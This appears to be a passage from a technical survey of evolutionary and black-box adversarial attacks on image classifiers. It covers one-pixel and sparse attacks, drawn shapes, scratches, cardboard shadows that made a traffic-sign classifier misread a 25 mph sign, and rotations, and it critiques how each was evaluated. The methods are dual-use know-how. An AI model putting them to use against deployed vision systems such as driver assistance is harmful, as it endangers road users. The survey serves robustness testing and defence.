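The Kaggle version contains rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged pictures, and Su and colleagues included pictures that the networks already mislabelled. The networks got 12% to 15% of the Kaggle pictures wrong, so those errors can explain only part of the gap. The damage probably matters more, since it makes the networks less confident even before the attack. The original figures are the relevant ones for a robustness test because they count only pictures that the network had labelled correctly. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also counts only such pictures.

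The average query counts for the Kaggle version probably refer to single attacks. Su and colleagues ran a separate attack for each of the nine wrong labels and counted a picture as fooled if any succeeded, so a full test of one picture would have taken several times as many queries.

The ImageNet experiment used 150 pictures and AlexNet, an early network with 57% accuracy. Changing one pixel changed the label of 16% of the pictures, after an average of 25,600 queries. The search had the same budget as on CIFAR-10 even though the pictures had about 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have found more errors.

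It is unclear how much differential evolution contributed to the attack's success. Su and colleagues compared it with random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle pictures. Random changes succeeded on 49.70% of pictures for the all-convolutional network, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16. However, Su and colleagues describe the random search as 100 attempts per picture but also state that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If the random search had only 100 attempts, much of differential evolution's advantage could come from using more evaluations.

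On the CIFAR-10 networks, the successful attacks changed each colour level of the chosen pixel by 123 to 145 on average, or about half the full range. The usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 allows a change of about 8 levels, so a PGD test under that limit could not have found these examples. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* argues that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

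Later measurements suggest that the two weaknesses are at least related. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, found that changing one pixel could cause an ordinary ResNet-18 to misclassify 28.4% of pictures. Adversarial training with PGD, under an L-infinity limit of about 0.03, reduced this to 14.0%, and a related method, TRADES, reduced it to 9.7%. Training against small changes across all pixels therefore gave considerable but far from complete protection against a large change to one pixel.

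### Finding every weak pixel

Zhao and colleagues wanted a map of all the pixels at which a single change fools the network. Their method, VrdAttack, keeps the five-number candidates but penalises those that crowd together. It divides each candidate's fitness by a count of its neighbours:

$$F'_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}, \qquad s(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{r}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two candidates' pixels and $r$ is the sharing radius (4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet). Suppose two candidates with fitness 0.9 and 0.8 are one pixel apart, and a third with fitness 0.5 is far from both. With a radius of 4, each of the first two has a neighbour count of 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so their shared fitness falls to 0.51 and 0.46. The third stays at 0.5 and now ranks above the second. VrdAttack pools parents and children and discards the half with the lower shared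 fitness, but always keeps the candidate with the best original fitness.

Zhao and colleagues compared VrdAttack with ten separate runs of the One Pixel Attack on 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. They also tried changing each of the 1,024 pixels, using a very small differential evolution search to choose its colour. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of weak pixels found per successfully attacked picture.

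| Search | ResNet-18 | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VrdAttack | 28.4% (37.3) | 32.6% (40.8) | 60.2% (41.7) |
| One Pixel Attack, ten runs | 27.2% (1.3) | 32.0% (1.9) | 58.4% (2.7) |
| Every pixel in turn | 28.5% (23.3) | 32.1% (31.9) | 60.0% (30.6) |

All three searches, including the one that visited every pixel, had almost the same success rate. This suggests that they found nearly all the images for which changing one pixel can fool the classifier. The ten runs of the One Pixel Attack took about nine times as long as VrdAttack and kept returning to the same few pixels.

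A pixel that is blank on either map may still be weak. The search that tried every pixel found fewer weak pixels than VrdAttack did, because 40 queries per pixel were often too few to find the right colour.

For pictures this small, a tester may not need evolution. Setting each pixel in turn to the eight most extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 255, takes 8,192 queries, compared with about 20,000 for VrdAttack. This method would miss pixels that need an intermediate colour, but it covers every position and gives the same answer each time. A tester with access to the gradients could instead run PGD on the three colour levels of one pixel at a time. Zhao and colleagues tried neither, so their results do not show that evolution finds one-pixel errors that a gradient attack would miss.

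Such enumeration requires many queries for larger pictures. At 40 queries per pixel, a 224 by 224 picture takes about two million, compared with 80,000 for VrdAttack. On 500 ImageNet pictures, VrdAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 10.7% and found about 22 weak pixels in each. Four runs of the One Pixel Attack fooled it on 10.6% and found about two in each.

Weak pixels often lie outside the object. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 60.6% of the vulnerable pictures had at least one weak pixel in the background, which held 29.2% of all weak pixels. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely on irrelevant details such as sky and sea. But they do not report how much of each picture is background. If background covers half of the average picture, weak pixels are rarer there than on the object.

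The maps also differ between networks. Only 9.8% of the tested pictures were vulnerable on all three networks, and the weak pixels overlapped by only 1.2%. A tester therefore has to make a new map for each network.

### Choosing several pixels at once

Trying every position is impractical when the attacker may change several pixels. There are about nine trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 1,024, and the best five need not include the best single one. The choice of pixels is discrete, and the set of allowed images is not convex, as with the pictures that each have one black disc.

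PGD can still project onto this set. After each step it keeps the changes to the $k$ pixels that moved furthest and resets all the others. Croce and Hein, who later built AutoAttack, used a projection of this kind for a sparse version of PGD in 2019. ("Sparse" attacks are those that alter few pixels.)

This projection tends to lock in the first choice of pixel. Suppose the attacker may change one pixel. The first step moves pixel A by 0.05 and pixel B by 0.04, so the projection keeps A and resets B. Even when the loss levels off and A stops moving, B still gets only as far as 0.04 before the next projection resets it. If B needed a change of 0.3 to fool the network, PGD would never reach it. The choice of A was based on the slope at the original picture, which doesn't show what a large change to B would do.

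Later gradient attacks try to avoid this trap. Sparse-PGD, from 2024, stores the colour changes separately from a score for each pixel, and selects the pixels with the highest scores. It updates both the colour changes and the scores by gradient, so an unselected pixel can build up its score over many steps.

Search methods can directly change which pixels are altered. Sparse-RS, a random search from the group behind Square Attack, keeps the number of altered pixels fixed and swaps some of them for others, accepting a swap if it improves the score. Its designers reported that it outperformed even the white-box sparse attacks of its time. SparseEvo, as Dong and colleagues describe it, uses only the model's labels rather than its scores. It evolves a mask that marks each pixel as altered or unaltered, and prefers masks that alter fewer pixels while the picture stays mislabelled.

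Sparse-RS outperformed white-box attacks, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Here the fault probably lay in how the gradient attacks chose pixels, as the example with A and B shows, and not necessarily in the models. Sparse-PGD's designers combine it with a black-box search to evaluate robustness, much as AutoAttack does. A tester who wants a reliable robust accuracy under a pixel limit should do the same.

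An error is also easier to study when few pixels are altered. Lin et al. (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, report a method that produces sparser examples, and use these examples to distinguish "obscuring noise" from "leading noise".

### The TU Delft experiments

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023), in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a search over a few pixels does better without estimating a gradient. They compared this search with BMI-FGSM, a black-box attack that uses differential evolution to estimate whether each pixel value should go up or down. BMI-FGSM then shifts each pixel accordingly across the whole image, as the fast gradient sign method does with a real gradient.

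The Delft method evolves lists of altered pixels, called masks, and each entry holds a position and a colour. It creates a child with one of three operators, each chosen with probability one third:

- **Add** inserts a random pixel whose colour is the original plus random noise. It may insert a second with probability 0.5, a third with probability 0.25, and so on.
- **Delete** removes one pixel, provided the mask has at least two.
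- **Change** applies the differential evolution rule to the colours, with a scale factor of 0.8.

The last operator can turn a pixel black as an odd side effect, because the method treats the pixel as black in any candidate that has not altered it. When none of the three candidates in the formula has altered the pixel, the result is 0 + 0.8 × (0 − 0) = 0. This must happen often early in a run, when the masks are short and rarely overlap. It probably helps explain why Bartlett and colleagues later saw their masks drift towards black pixels. It also means that "pure" differential evolution here depends a good deal on random additions and deletions.

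The search minimizes a fitness value, the gap between the two highest probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 give a fitness of 0.35. Once the label changes, the search raises the probability of the new label instead. The single-objective version, Pixel-SOO, uses only this fitness. The multi-objective version, Pixel-MOO, also minimizes the number of altered pixels, and keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.

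Bartlett and colleagues used 50 ImageNet pictures from different classes, all of which VGG19 labelled correctly with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. They left out pictures above 0.9 because those labels might be too hard to change. The high success rates that follow therefore do not apply to pictures on which the network is nearly certain. Every attack had a population of 20 and at most 400 generations, or about 8,000 queries, and ran ten times on each picture.

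| Attack on VGG16 | Pictures fooled in at least one run | Mean altered pixels | Mean generations | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI-FGSM | 11 of 50 | 8,872 | 178 | 1,857 s |
| Pixel-SOO | 50 of 50 | 67 | 32 | 176 s |
| Pixel-MOO | 50 of 50 | 54 | 90 | 547 s |

(The means for BMI-FGSM cover only the pictures on which it succeeded.)

The two Delft versions also ran on VGG19 and three ResNets. Pixel-SOO had a significantly higher success rate on 6 to 17 of the 50 pictures, depending on the network, and Fisher's exact test found no significant difference on the rest. A Wilcoxon test on the number of altered pixels favoured Pixel-MOO on 31 to 36 pictures per network, usually by a large margin.

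### A weak rival

The comparison between the two Delft versions is sound, with repeated runs and suitable tests. The comparison with BMI-FGSM is much weaker. Bartlett and colleagues describe BMI-FGSM as needing hundreds of candidates and thousands of iterations, yet they gave it 20 candidates and 400 generations. This is a fair test of which attack works with little computation, but it cannot show which would find more errors with much more.

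BMI-FGSM may also have received its pictures in the wrong form. In one example, its code labelled a photograph of a grey fox as a garbage truck before the attack began. Bartlett and colleagues suspect its preprocessing. On another picture, the attack needed a median of zero generations to succeed. If the network received distorted pictures, BMI-FGSM's successes and failures are both weak evidence of how well it can attack VGG16.

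The running times favour the Delft method because it ran on graphics processors, while BMI-FGSM would run only on ordinary ones. On the ResNets, a single run of BMI-FGSM often took more than seven hours and found nothing, so Bartlett and colleagues left those results out, which leaves only one network in the comparison.

The pixel counts come from attacks with different aims. BMI-FGSM spreads faint changes over the picture, as PGD does under an L-infinity limit, while the Delft method makes strong changes to a few pixels. Altering 67 pixels instead of 8,872 is an improvement only if the tester cares about the number of pixels changed. Many of the Delft pictures would probably exceed an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

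Even a clear win over BMI-FGSM would not establish a win over white-box PGD, because BMI-FGSM estimates the direction of the gradient from queries, whereas PGD computes it exactly. Nor would it establish a win over the earlier white-box attacks that BMI-FGSM reportedly outperformed, because the two comparisons used different budgets and allowed different changes. GenAttack also beat an attack that estimates gradients (ZOO) without outdoing a white-box one. A useful test would give sparse-PGD and the Delft search the same 50 pictures and the same limit on altered pixels.

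### Five variants and a clean-up

The extension, *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024), improves the comparison among evolutionary methods but does not rerun BMI-FGSM or add a white-box attack. It tests five variants on 150 pictures and the same five networks, for up to 600 generations. The variants share the add, delete and change operators but differ in how they select survivors. Each variant runs ten times on every combination of picture and network, for a total of 37,500 runs.

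A Friedman test, which ranks the variants on each picture, showed significant differences, and a Nemenyi test identified which pairs differed. The single-objective variant had the highest success rate. NSGA-II, the selection method behind Pixel-MOO, altered the fewest pixels. MOEA/D, which combines the two aims in many different weighted sums, came close to the best success rate but altered far more pixels than any other variant.

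Bartlett and colleagues then reduced the successful masks by picking altered pixels at random and moving their colours back towards the original in steps of 20%, as long as the label stayed wrong. A pixel that returned to its original colour was dropped from the mask. On a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel, this reduced the single-objective mask from 28 pixels to 3 and the NSGA-II mask from 16 to 2. The MOEA/D mask shrank from 6,098 pixels to 3, though this took 4,893 seconds.

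Nearly all of those 6,098 changes were therefore unnecessary. The search had kept them because its selection pressure was too weak to remove them. The size of a mask before cleaning is only an upper limit on the number of pixels an attacker needs, so a tester should clean up the results of all sparse attacks before comparing them.

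## Circles, scratches and shadows placed on the image

A few numbers can describe a whole shape, whereas a sparse attack needs a position and a colour for every altered pixel. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) builds adversarial examples from overlapping transparent shapes, a technique borrowed from programs that imitate pictures with coloured polygons. Other researchers have drawn shapes that imitate scratches on a photograph or shadows on a traffic sign.

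### A hundred circles in 700 numbers

Art-Attack describes a circle with seven numbers: two for the centre, one for the radius, three for the colour and one for the transparency. A triangle takes ten numbers, including six for its corners, and a rectangle takes eight. Every number lies between 0 and 1. The attack scales the positions to the size of the picture and rounds them to whole pixels. On a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture, a circle's radius is at most about 5 pixels, while triangles and rectangles can be any size.

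The attack draws the shapes one on top of another and then clips every pixel value to within 0.05 of the original. Suppose a pixel has a red level of 0.5, and a circle with a red level of 0.9 covers it at 30% opacity. The usual blending rule gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. A second circle, with a red level of 0.1 and 50% opacity, lowers this to 0.36, and clipping raises it to 0.45. If the attack draws the same circles in the opposite order, the pixel ends at 0.48 and needs no clipping. The attack therefore also has to find an order for the shapes.

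Describing a hundred circles takes 700 numbers, less than a quarter of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Adjusting one circle can change about 80 neighbouring pixels, so a single query is more likely to show a measurable difference in the classifier's scores than if one pixel had changed. But 700 numbers cannot set 3,072 values independently, so the circles cannot reproduce most patterns of fine noise.

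Clipping keeps every picture that Art-Attack produces within the L-infinity limit that PGD searches directly, so a bright red circle ends up as a faint tint. The circles are therefore a way of searching the usual set of small changes, much like the squares in Square Attack, and the results provide little evidence about robustness to circular stickers.

### One candidate and three kinds of shape

Art-Attack keeps only one candidate. At each step it copies the candidate, picks one of the shapes at random and changes a random selection of that shape's numbers. It either replaces them with new random values or adds amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 and clips the results to between 0 and 1. It occasionally also changes the order in which the shapes are drawn. The copy replaces the candidate only if it scores higher on the fitness function, which is the same as GenAttack's. Like Square Attack, this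 is a random search rather than a genetic algorithm.

The chance of drawing entirely new values rises by 7.5 percentage points with each failed step and resets to zero after a success. After 14 failures in a row, every change is a new random draw, which helps the search leave a region where small adjustments have stopped working.

Williams and Li attacked three CIFAR-10 networks of the types Su and colleagues had used: an all-convolutional network, Network in Network and a VGG network. For each of 100 correctly labelled pictures, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes, with at most 10,000 queries per attempt. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three networks.

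| Shapes | Numbers to search | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 35 | 54.4–58.6% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94.3–99.0% | 893–1,089 |
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73.0–80.9% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90.0–95.8% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 74.6–82.7% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89.4–95.8% | 1,199–1,556 |
| One Pixel Attack, 1 pixel | 5 | 4.1–9.6% | 550–805 |
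| One Pixel Attack, 5 pixels | 25 | 13.3–26.7% | 2,756–3,251 |

Increasing the number of circles helped most between 5 and 20. Adding too many triangles or rectangles lowered the success rate and raised the number of queries, which Williams and Li attribute to the larger search space. Because a large number of circles worked best, they also suggest that networks are especially weak against noise in small patches.

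The experiment can't separate the effect of shape from the effect of size. Only the circles had a size limit, so five of them could cover at most about 400 of the 1,024 pixels, while five triangles could cover nearly the whole image. That alone may explain why five circles did so badly. A fair comparison would give circles and triangles the same maximum area.

### How strong were the rival attacks?

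According to Williams and Li, even the worst version of Art-Attack beat GenAttack and the gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues on all three networks, and the best version needed up to 50% fewer queries. The worst version in the table succeeded in less than 59% of attempts, so GenAttack must have done worse. Yet Alzantot and colleagues reported a 96.5% success rate for GenAttack on CIFAR-10, also with targeted attacks and a limit of 0.05. They tested it on a different network with a query budget ten times larger, but half of the successful attacks took no more than 804 queries.

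A more likely cause is that Williams and Li made both rival attacks evolve noise on an 8 by 8 grid and then enlarge it. This produces smooth, blurry noise, whereas circles have sharp edges. The grid has 192 values, so GenAttack searched over far fewer numbers than Art-Attack did with 100 circles. Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, say that circles improve efficiency by reducing the number of parameters. The CIFAR-10 comparison suggests that the kind of pattern the parameters can produce matters at least as much as their number.

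AutoZOOM's published success rate is 100%, but none of its pictures met the limit. Their largest pixel change averaged more than 0.4, eight times the allowed amount. The One Pixel Attack has a different limit, so its low success rate doesn't show that it searches badly. Williams and Li did not run Square Attack or a white-box attack, the two comparisons that would matter most to a tester working under an L-infinity limit.

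A later attack, Williams and Li's *CamoPatch*, uses circles to paint a small square patch on ImageNet pictures, with no limit on how much a pixel may change. Once a patch causes an error, the search selects for patches that look more like the area they cover. Williams and Li report success rates better than or comparable to those of other patch attacks, with less visible patches.

### Scratches drawn as curves

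Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, imitate the scratches found on old printed photographs. Each scratch is a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by a few points. It starts at $P_0$, ends at $P_2$ and bends towards $P_1$:

$$B(t) = \frac{(1-t)^2 P_0 + 2(1-t)t\,W P_1 + t^2 P_2}{(1-t)^2 + 2(1-t)t\,W + t^2}$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $B(t)$ moves along the scratch. The weight $W$, between 0 and 7, sets how strongly the curve bends. For example, suppose $P_0 = (4, 16)$, $P_1 = (16, 4)$ and $P_2 = (28, 16)$. If $W$ is 0, the curve is a straight line and passes through (16, 16) at $t = 0.5$. At the same $t$, it passes through (16, 10) if $W$ is 1 and (16, 5.5) if $W$ is 7. Each scratch has ten parameters: six coordinates, the weight and three colour levels.

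Jere and colleagues evolved these numbers by differential evolution, with 50 candidates and at most 50 generations. In tests against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, targeted attacks succeeded in 66% of cases with one scratch, 87% with two and 92% with three. Successful attacks took about 700 to 1,100 queries on average, and the scratches covered 4% to 7% of the picture. Straight lines succeeded somewhat less often, at 61%, 75% and 83%, but covered fewer pixels.

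ImageNet images were much harder to attack. Targeted attacks failed to converge, so the researchers tried only to cause a wrong label of any kind. Two curved scratches did this for 70% of the images, after about 30,000 queries on average.

The paper's abstract gives higher success rates, 98.77% on ImageNet and 97.20% on CIFAR-10, but these come from a different attack, which places four scratches at random, keeps them there, and uses CMA-ES to evolve a separate colour for every pixel in them. It also lets pixel values fall below 0 or rise above 1, which ordinary image files cannot store. All of the successful ImageNet examples contained such values. Clipping the values to the valid range restored the correct label for 66% of the ImageNet examples and 53% of the CIFAR-10 examples. When Jere and colleagues tried fixed scratches with only valid colours, the attack succeeded about 2% of the time.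 The lower figures, from scratches that can move but keep valid colours, are therefore the better ones for a tester to use.

The comparison with the One Pixel Attack also needs care because the two attacks change different numbers of pixels. On a VGG-16 network, attacks with one scratch, which changed nearly 40 pixels, succeeded in 76% of cases within 2,500 queries, while attacks on one pixel succeeded in 6% within 20,000.

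Jere and colleagues describe one of their tests as physical, though it took place entirely on computers. They submitted digitally scratched pictures to Microsoft's online captioning service and used its confidence as the fitness. With three scratches and up to 2,500 queries, they reduced the confidence in one caption from 0.87 to 0.25. The service described a passenger jet as people flying kites, and in one case it returned no caption. The test shows that the attack can work on a commercial system whose gradients are hidden, but the researchers give no success rate and did not scratch a real print. A follow-up, *Adversarial Scratches* (2022), calls its scratches deployable and limits their colour levels to the valid range of 0 to 255.

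### Shadows on traffic signs

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) darken a triangular part of a traffic sign. They measured real shadows in 400 photographs and found that lightness in the shaded areas was on average 0.43 times that of the unshaded areas, while colour changed much less. Their attack therefore multiplies the lightness inside the triangle by 0.43 and leaves the colour unchanged. Only the six coordinates of the triangle's corners remain to be found. A particle swarm searches for the corners that give the correct label the lowest score, and restarts up to four times if it fails.

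In digital tests, the shadows fooled a classifier of American signs on 98.23% of the pictures and a classifier of German signs on 90.47%. Successful attacks took only 91 and 127 queries on average, respectively. Weaker shadows that kept 70% of the lightness reduced the success rates to 73% and 67%. Using nine-sided polygons instead of triangles raised the original rates slightly, to over 99% and 97%, but Zhong and colleagues kept triangles because they look more natural and are easier to make.

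The researchers give no success rate for random triangles. The search varies only six numbers and needs about a hundred queries per success, so random draws might have found many of the same errors, as they did for shifts of hue and saturation.

For the physical tests, the search had to find a triangle that still worked when the camera moved. It averaged the score over the original picture and ten copies with altered brightness, viewing angle, blur and shadow strength. After finding a wrong label, it ran again to make that label more stable.

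Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues used a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow on one 25 mph speed limit sign and filmed it while moving closer. The classifier mislabelled all 220 frames, 96% of them as 35 mph. Indoors, they lit four signs with a flashlight in a dark stairwell. The classifier mislabelled 95% of the frames for one sign and all the frames for the other three.

These results show that the attack can work on signs filmed in real light, but the evidence comes from only five videos of four kinds of sign. The large number of frames adds little because successive frames are nearly identical. The researchers also marked the sign's position by hand in each outdoor frame, which a car's software would have to do by itself. They report no results for the same signs without a shadow or with an arbitrary one. In a further test, they simulated the sun's movement digitally, and a fixed piece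 of cardboard fooled the classifier only around 8:30 in the morning.

### Why a hard edge blocks the gradient

If a drawing program darkens a pixel only when a shape covers its centre, the gradient with respect to the position of the shape's edge is zero almost everywhere, as with rounded pixel values. For example, a dark shape might cover everything to the left of an edge in a row of pixels with centres at 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 and so on. Moving the edge from 10.6 to 11.4 changes nothing, but when it passes 11.5, one more pixel turns dark. Colour and transparency don't have this problem, because a slightly darker shape makes every covered pixel slightly darker.

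Estimating the gradient from queries runs into the same difficulty. Zhong and colleagues tried ZOO before the particle swarm and found that ZOO's estimates either vanished or exploded. They suspect that the rounded coordinates and the yes-or-no test for whether a pixel lies inside the triangle caused this. Moving a corner slightly usually leaves the picture unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. But if ZOO moves a corner by 0.0001 pixels each way, crosses a rounding threshold and changes the score by 0.02, the estimated slope is 0.02 ÷ 0.0002 = 100. Larger steps would help, as they do for tone curves.

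An attacker with access to the model can change how the program draws the edge so that it darkens each pixel in proportion to how much of the pixel the shape covers. If the edge moves from 11.3 to 11.4, the pixel between 11 and 12 goes from 30% to 40% of the full effect, and the loss changes smoothly.

Computer graphics researchers have worked on this problem for years because they want to adjust three-dimensional models until the rendered image matches a photograph. *DiffSoup* (2026) still describes gradients for opaque shapes as challenging because of the jumps at their outlines and shapes that hide one another. *Elastic Triangle Splatting* (2026) lists several ways around the jumps, including blurring the outline and blending shapes according to probabilities.

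### Outlines that a gradient can change

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, apply this idea to shapes that fool or trigger a network. They describe the outline as a sum of rotating terms:

$$F(t) = \sum_{k=-K}^{K} c_k e^{ikt}$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to $2\pi$, $F(t)$ traces the outline once. Its real part gives the horizontal position and its imaginary part the vertical position. The coefficient $c_0$ sets the centre, $c_1$ and $c_{-1}$ set a basic ellipse, and the others add finer detail. With $K = 10$ there are 21 complex coefficients, or 42 real numbers. Penalties discourage spiky outlines by keeping the ellipse larger than the details.

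To fill in the shape, the method computes a winding number for each pixel, which counts how many times the outline goes around it. For a simple outline this is 1 inside and 0 outside. The exact winding number would bring back the hard edge, but Wang and colleagues approximate it from a limited number of points on the outline, which makes the edge slightly soft. For a circle drawn with 100 evenly spaced points, a pixel in a direction halfway between two of them gets the value

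$$\frac{1}{1 + r^{100}}$$

where $r$ is its distance from the centre divided by the circle's radius. This gives 0.95 at $r = 0.97$, 0.5 on the outline and 0.05 at $r = 1.03$. Near the edge, the value therefore changes smoothly when the outline moves, so an attacker can calculate how each coefficient affects the loss. If the final mark must have a hard edge, as a sticker does, the tester has to redraw it that way and query the model again.

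Wang and colleagues first optimised pale shapes on a black background until ImageNet classifiers gave them a chosen label. With $K$ above 20, this worked for more than 96% of the 1,000 classes on most of the seven networks, and for about 90% on the Swin Transformer. This shows that gradients can shape an outline very effectively, but the pictures are not adversarial examples, because they were not made by altering correctly labelled photographs. The shape for "tench", a kind of fish, also looks like a fish.

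Their masks come closer to a robustness test. They optimised a shape to cover as little of a photograph as possible while still changing its label. Covering 26% of a picture of a great white shark, including its teeth and dorsal fin, led ResNet-50 to label it a hammerhead. Covering the face of a boxer dog, 11% of the picture, changed the label to basenji. These are single examples, and covering the face removes much of what a person would use to tell the breeds apart.

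The strongest evidence that the outline itself matters comes from tests on programs that detect people. In one photograph, a white rectangle, ellipse, triangle or star on a person left the detector's confidence between 93% and 95%. An optimised white shape of similar area reduced it to 16%. On 140 photographs, more detailed outlines made the attack more successful, and it also worked on two other detectors. Wang and colleagues expect shapes to survive changes of light better than coloured patterns do, but all of their tests were digital.

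Drawn shapes therefore don't inherently require a gradient-free search. A soft edge would give usable gradients for the centre and radius of Art-Attack's circles, the corners of Zhong's triangles and the control points of Jere's scratches. Only the drawing order of Art-Attack's shapes would remain a discrete choice. Wang and colleagues call black-box methods for curved outlines inefficient, but they didn't test any on the same task, so their results don't show which approach finds more errors.

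Gradients also give only local information about where to place a shadow. With a soft-edged triangle, the gradient at each corner depends only on pixels near the outline. An attacker using gradients therefore needs many starting points, because the same shadow might be far more harmful on the other side of the sign. A swarm tests distant positions from the beginning, and it needs few queries because only six numbers define the triangle. A tester who owns the model could use the swarm to find promising positions and then the gradient to adjust the outline.

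### Robustness to one kind of mark

Jere and colleagues also attacked a network with a formal guarantee against changes confined to a 5 by 5 square. Their scratches succeeded on only 2.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures when confined to such a square, but on 34% when they could go anywhere. The network was thus much less protected against long, thin marks than against those the guarantee covered. Its ordinary accuracy was also low, at 37%.

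Simple filters can be just as specific. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, restored the correct label for all the scratched ImageNet pictures tested and 48% of those from CIFAR-10. JPEG compression restored none of the ImageNet labels. The median filter works because it removes thin lines, so it would presumably do little against a shadow, which darkens a whole area evenly. The filter also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94% to 80%.

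Training a classifier on one type of mark partly protects it against that type. Zhong and colleagues retrained their sign classifiers with random shadows, which lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The attack's success rate then fell from 98% to 59% on American signs and from 90% to 74% on German ones, and successful attacks took several times as many queries. The researchers did not test the retrained classifiers on scratches or stickers.

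## Rotated images and objects in unusual poses

Rotating an image by a few degrees or shifting it by a few pixels can also change the label a classifier gives it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) searched a small set of these rotations and shifts both with PGD and by trying hundreds of settings in turn. Trying the settings in turn found far more errors. This comparison is more direct than most tests of genetic attacks because PGD had full access to the networks and both methods searched the same set.

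### Three numbers and 775 queries

The attacker chooses an angle of up to 30° in either direction, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Each shift can be up to about 10% of the picture's size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Black pixels fill any space left empty. Bilinear interpolation determines the new pixel values. Its weights change gradually with the angle and the shifts, so PGD can compute a gradient for all three.

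PGD started from a random setting and took 200 steps. The grid search tried 31 angles and five values for each of the two shifts, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 settings. Another attack tried ten random settings and kept the one on which the network did worst. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
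| One random setting | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, 63% of the pictures were still correctly labelled under PGD, compared with less than 3% under the grid search. Even ten random settings lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all three datasets. Rotation was more harmful than shifting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 25% with a grid of rotations alone and to 66% with a grid of shifts alone.

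Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, so Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this lost content explained the drop in accuracy. They trained new networks on pictures with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view when rotated. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, so cropping was not the main cause.

The grid search can miss errors too. Its angles are 2° apart, and its shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart, so a setting that causes an error may lie between the ones it tries. Its results are therefore still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

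### A loss with many separate peaks

To find out why PGD did so badly, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random pictures against rotation angle and horizontal shift. The plots for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have many separate peaks, most of them low. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where PGD has no slope to follow.

Suppose that turning a picture clockwise raises the loss slightly until 6°, lowers it until 12° and then raises it to a much higher peak at 22°, where the label changes. If PGD starts at 4°, it climbs to 6° and stays there. It reaches the higher peak only if it starts between 12° and 30°, which is 30% of the allowed range. A grid search reaches 22° regardless of how the loss changes at other angles.

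By contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that for small changes to every pixel, PGD runs from 100,000 starting points ended with similar losses. An attacker who can change thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction in which the loss still rises. With only three numbers to change, an attacker has far fewer ways to escape a poor local maximum. The ordinary networks in the table were not designed to resist attacks, so this difficulty does not come from a defence masking their gradients.

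Low peaks cannot be the whole explanation, though. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was slightly higher after 200 steps of PGD than after one random setting, and on ImageNet the two were almost equal. PGD starts from a random setting, so climbing even a low peak should have reduced accuracy further. The steps may have been too large for such an uneven loss, or the attack may have had some other fault. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against small pixel changes provides a fairer test. PGD reduced its accuracy to 33%, compared with 58% for one random setting, so the gradient was clearly useful. But ten random settings reduced it to 19%, and the grid search to 6%.

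For many ImageNet pictures, the angles that fool the network form several separate ranges with harmless angles between them. A genetic algorithm that averages two harmful angles during crossover can therefore produce a harmless one.

### Random poses of three-dimensional objects

Rotating a photograph of a bus cannot reveal its underside, so Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used rendering software to show 30 three-dimensional models, including 20 vehicles, in new poses. Six numbers describe a pose, three for position and three for rotation. Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when they showed each object from 36 ordinary views. When the poses were chosen at random, it labelled only 3.09% correctly for the median object.

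That figure is an average over random poses, not the result of an attack that searches for the worst one. The poses included every possible rotation and a wide range of distances, and the network did best when the object was near the camera. Some of the errors must come from objects too small for anyone to recognise. A tester interested in self-driving cars would need to give more weight to the poses that cars are likely to encounter.

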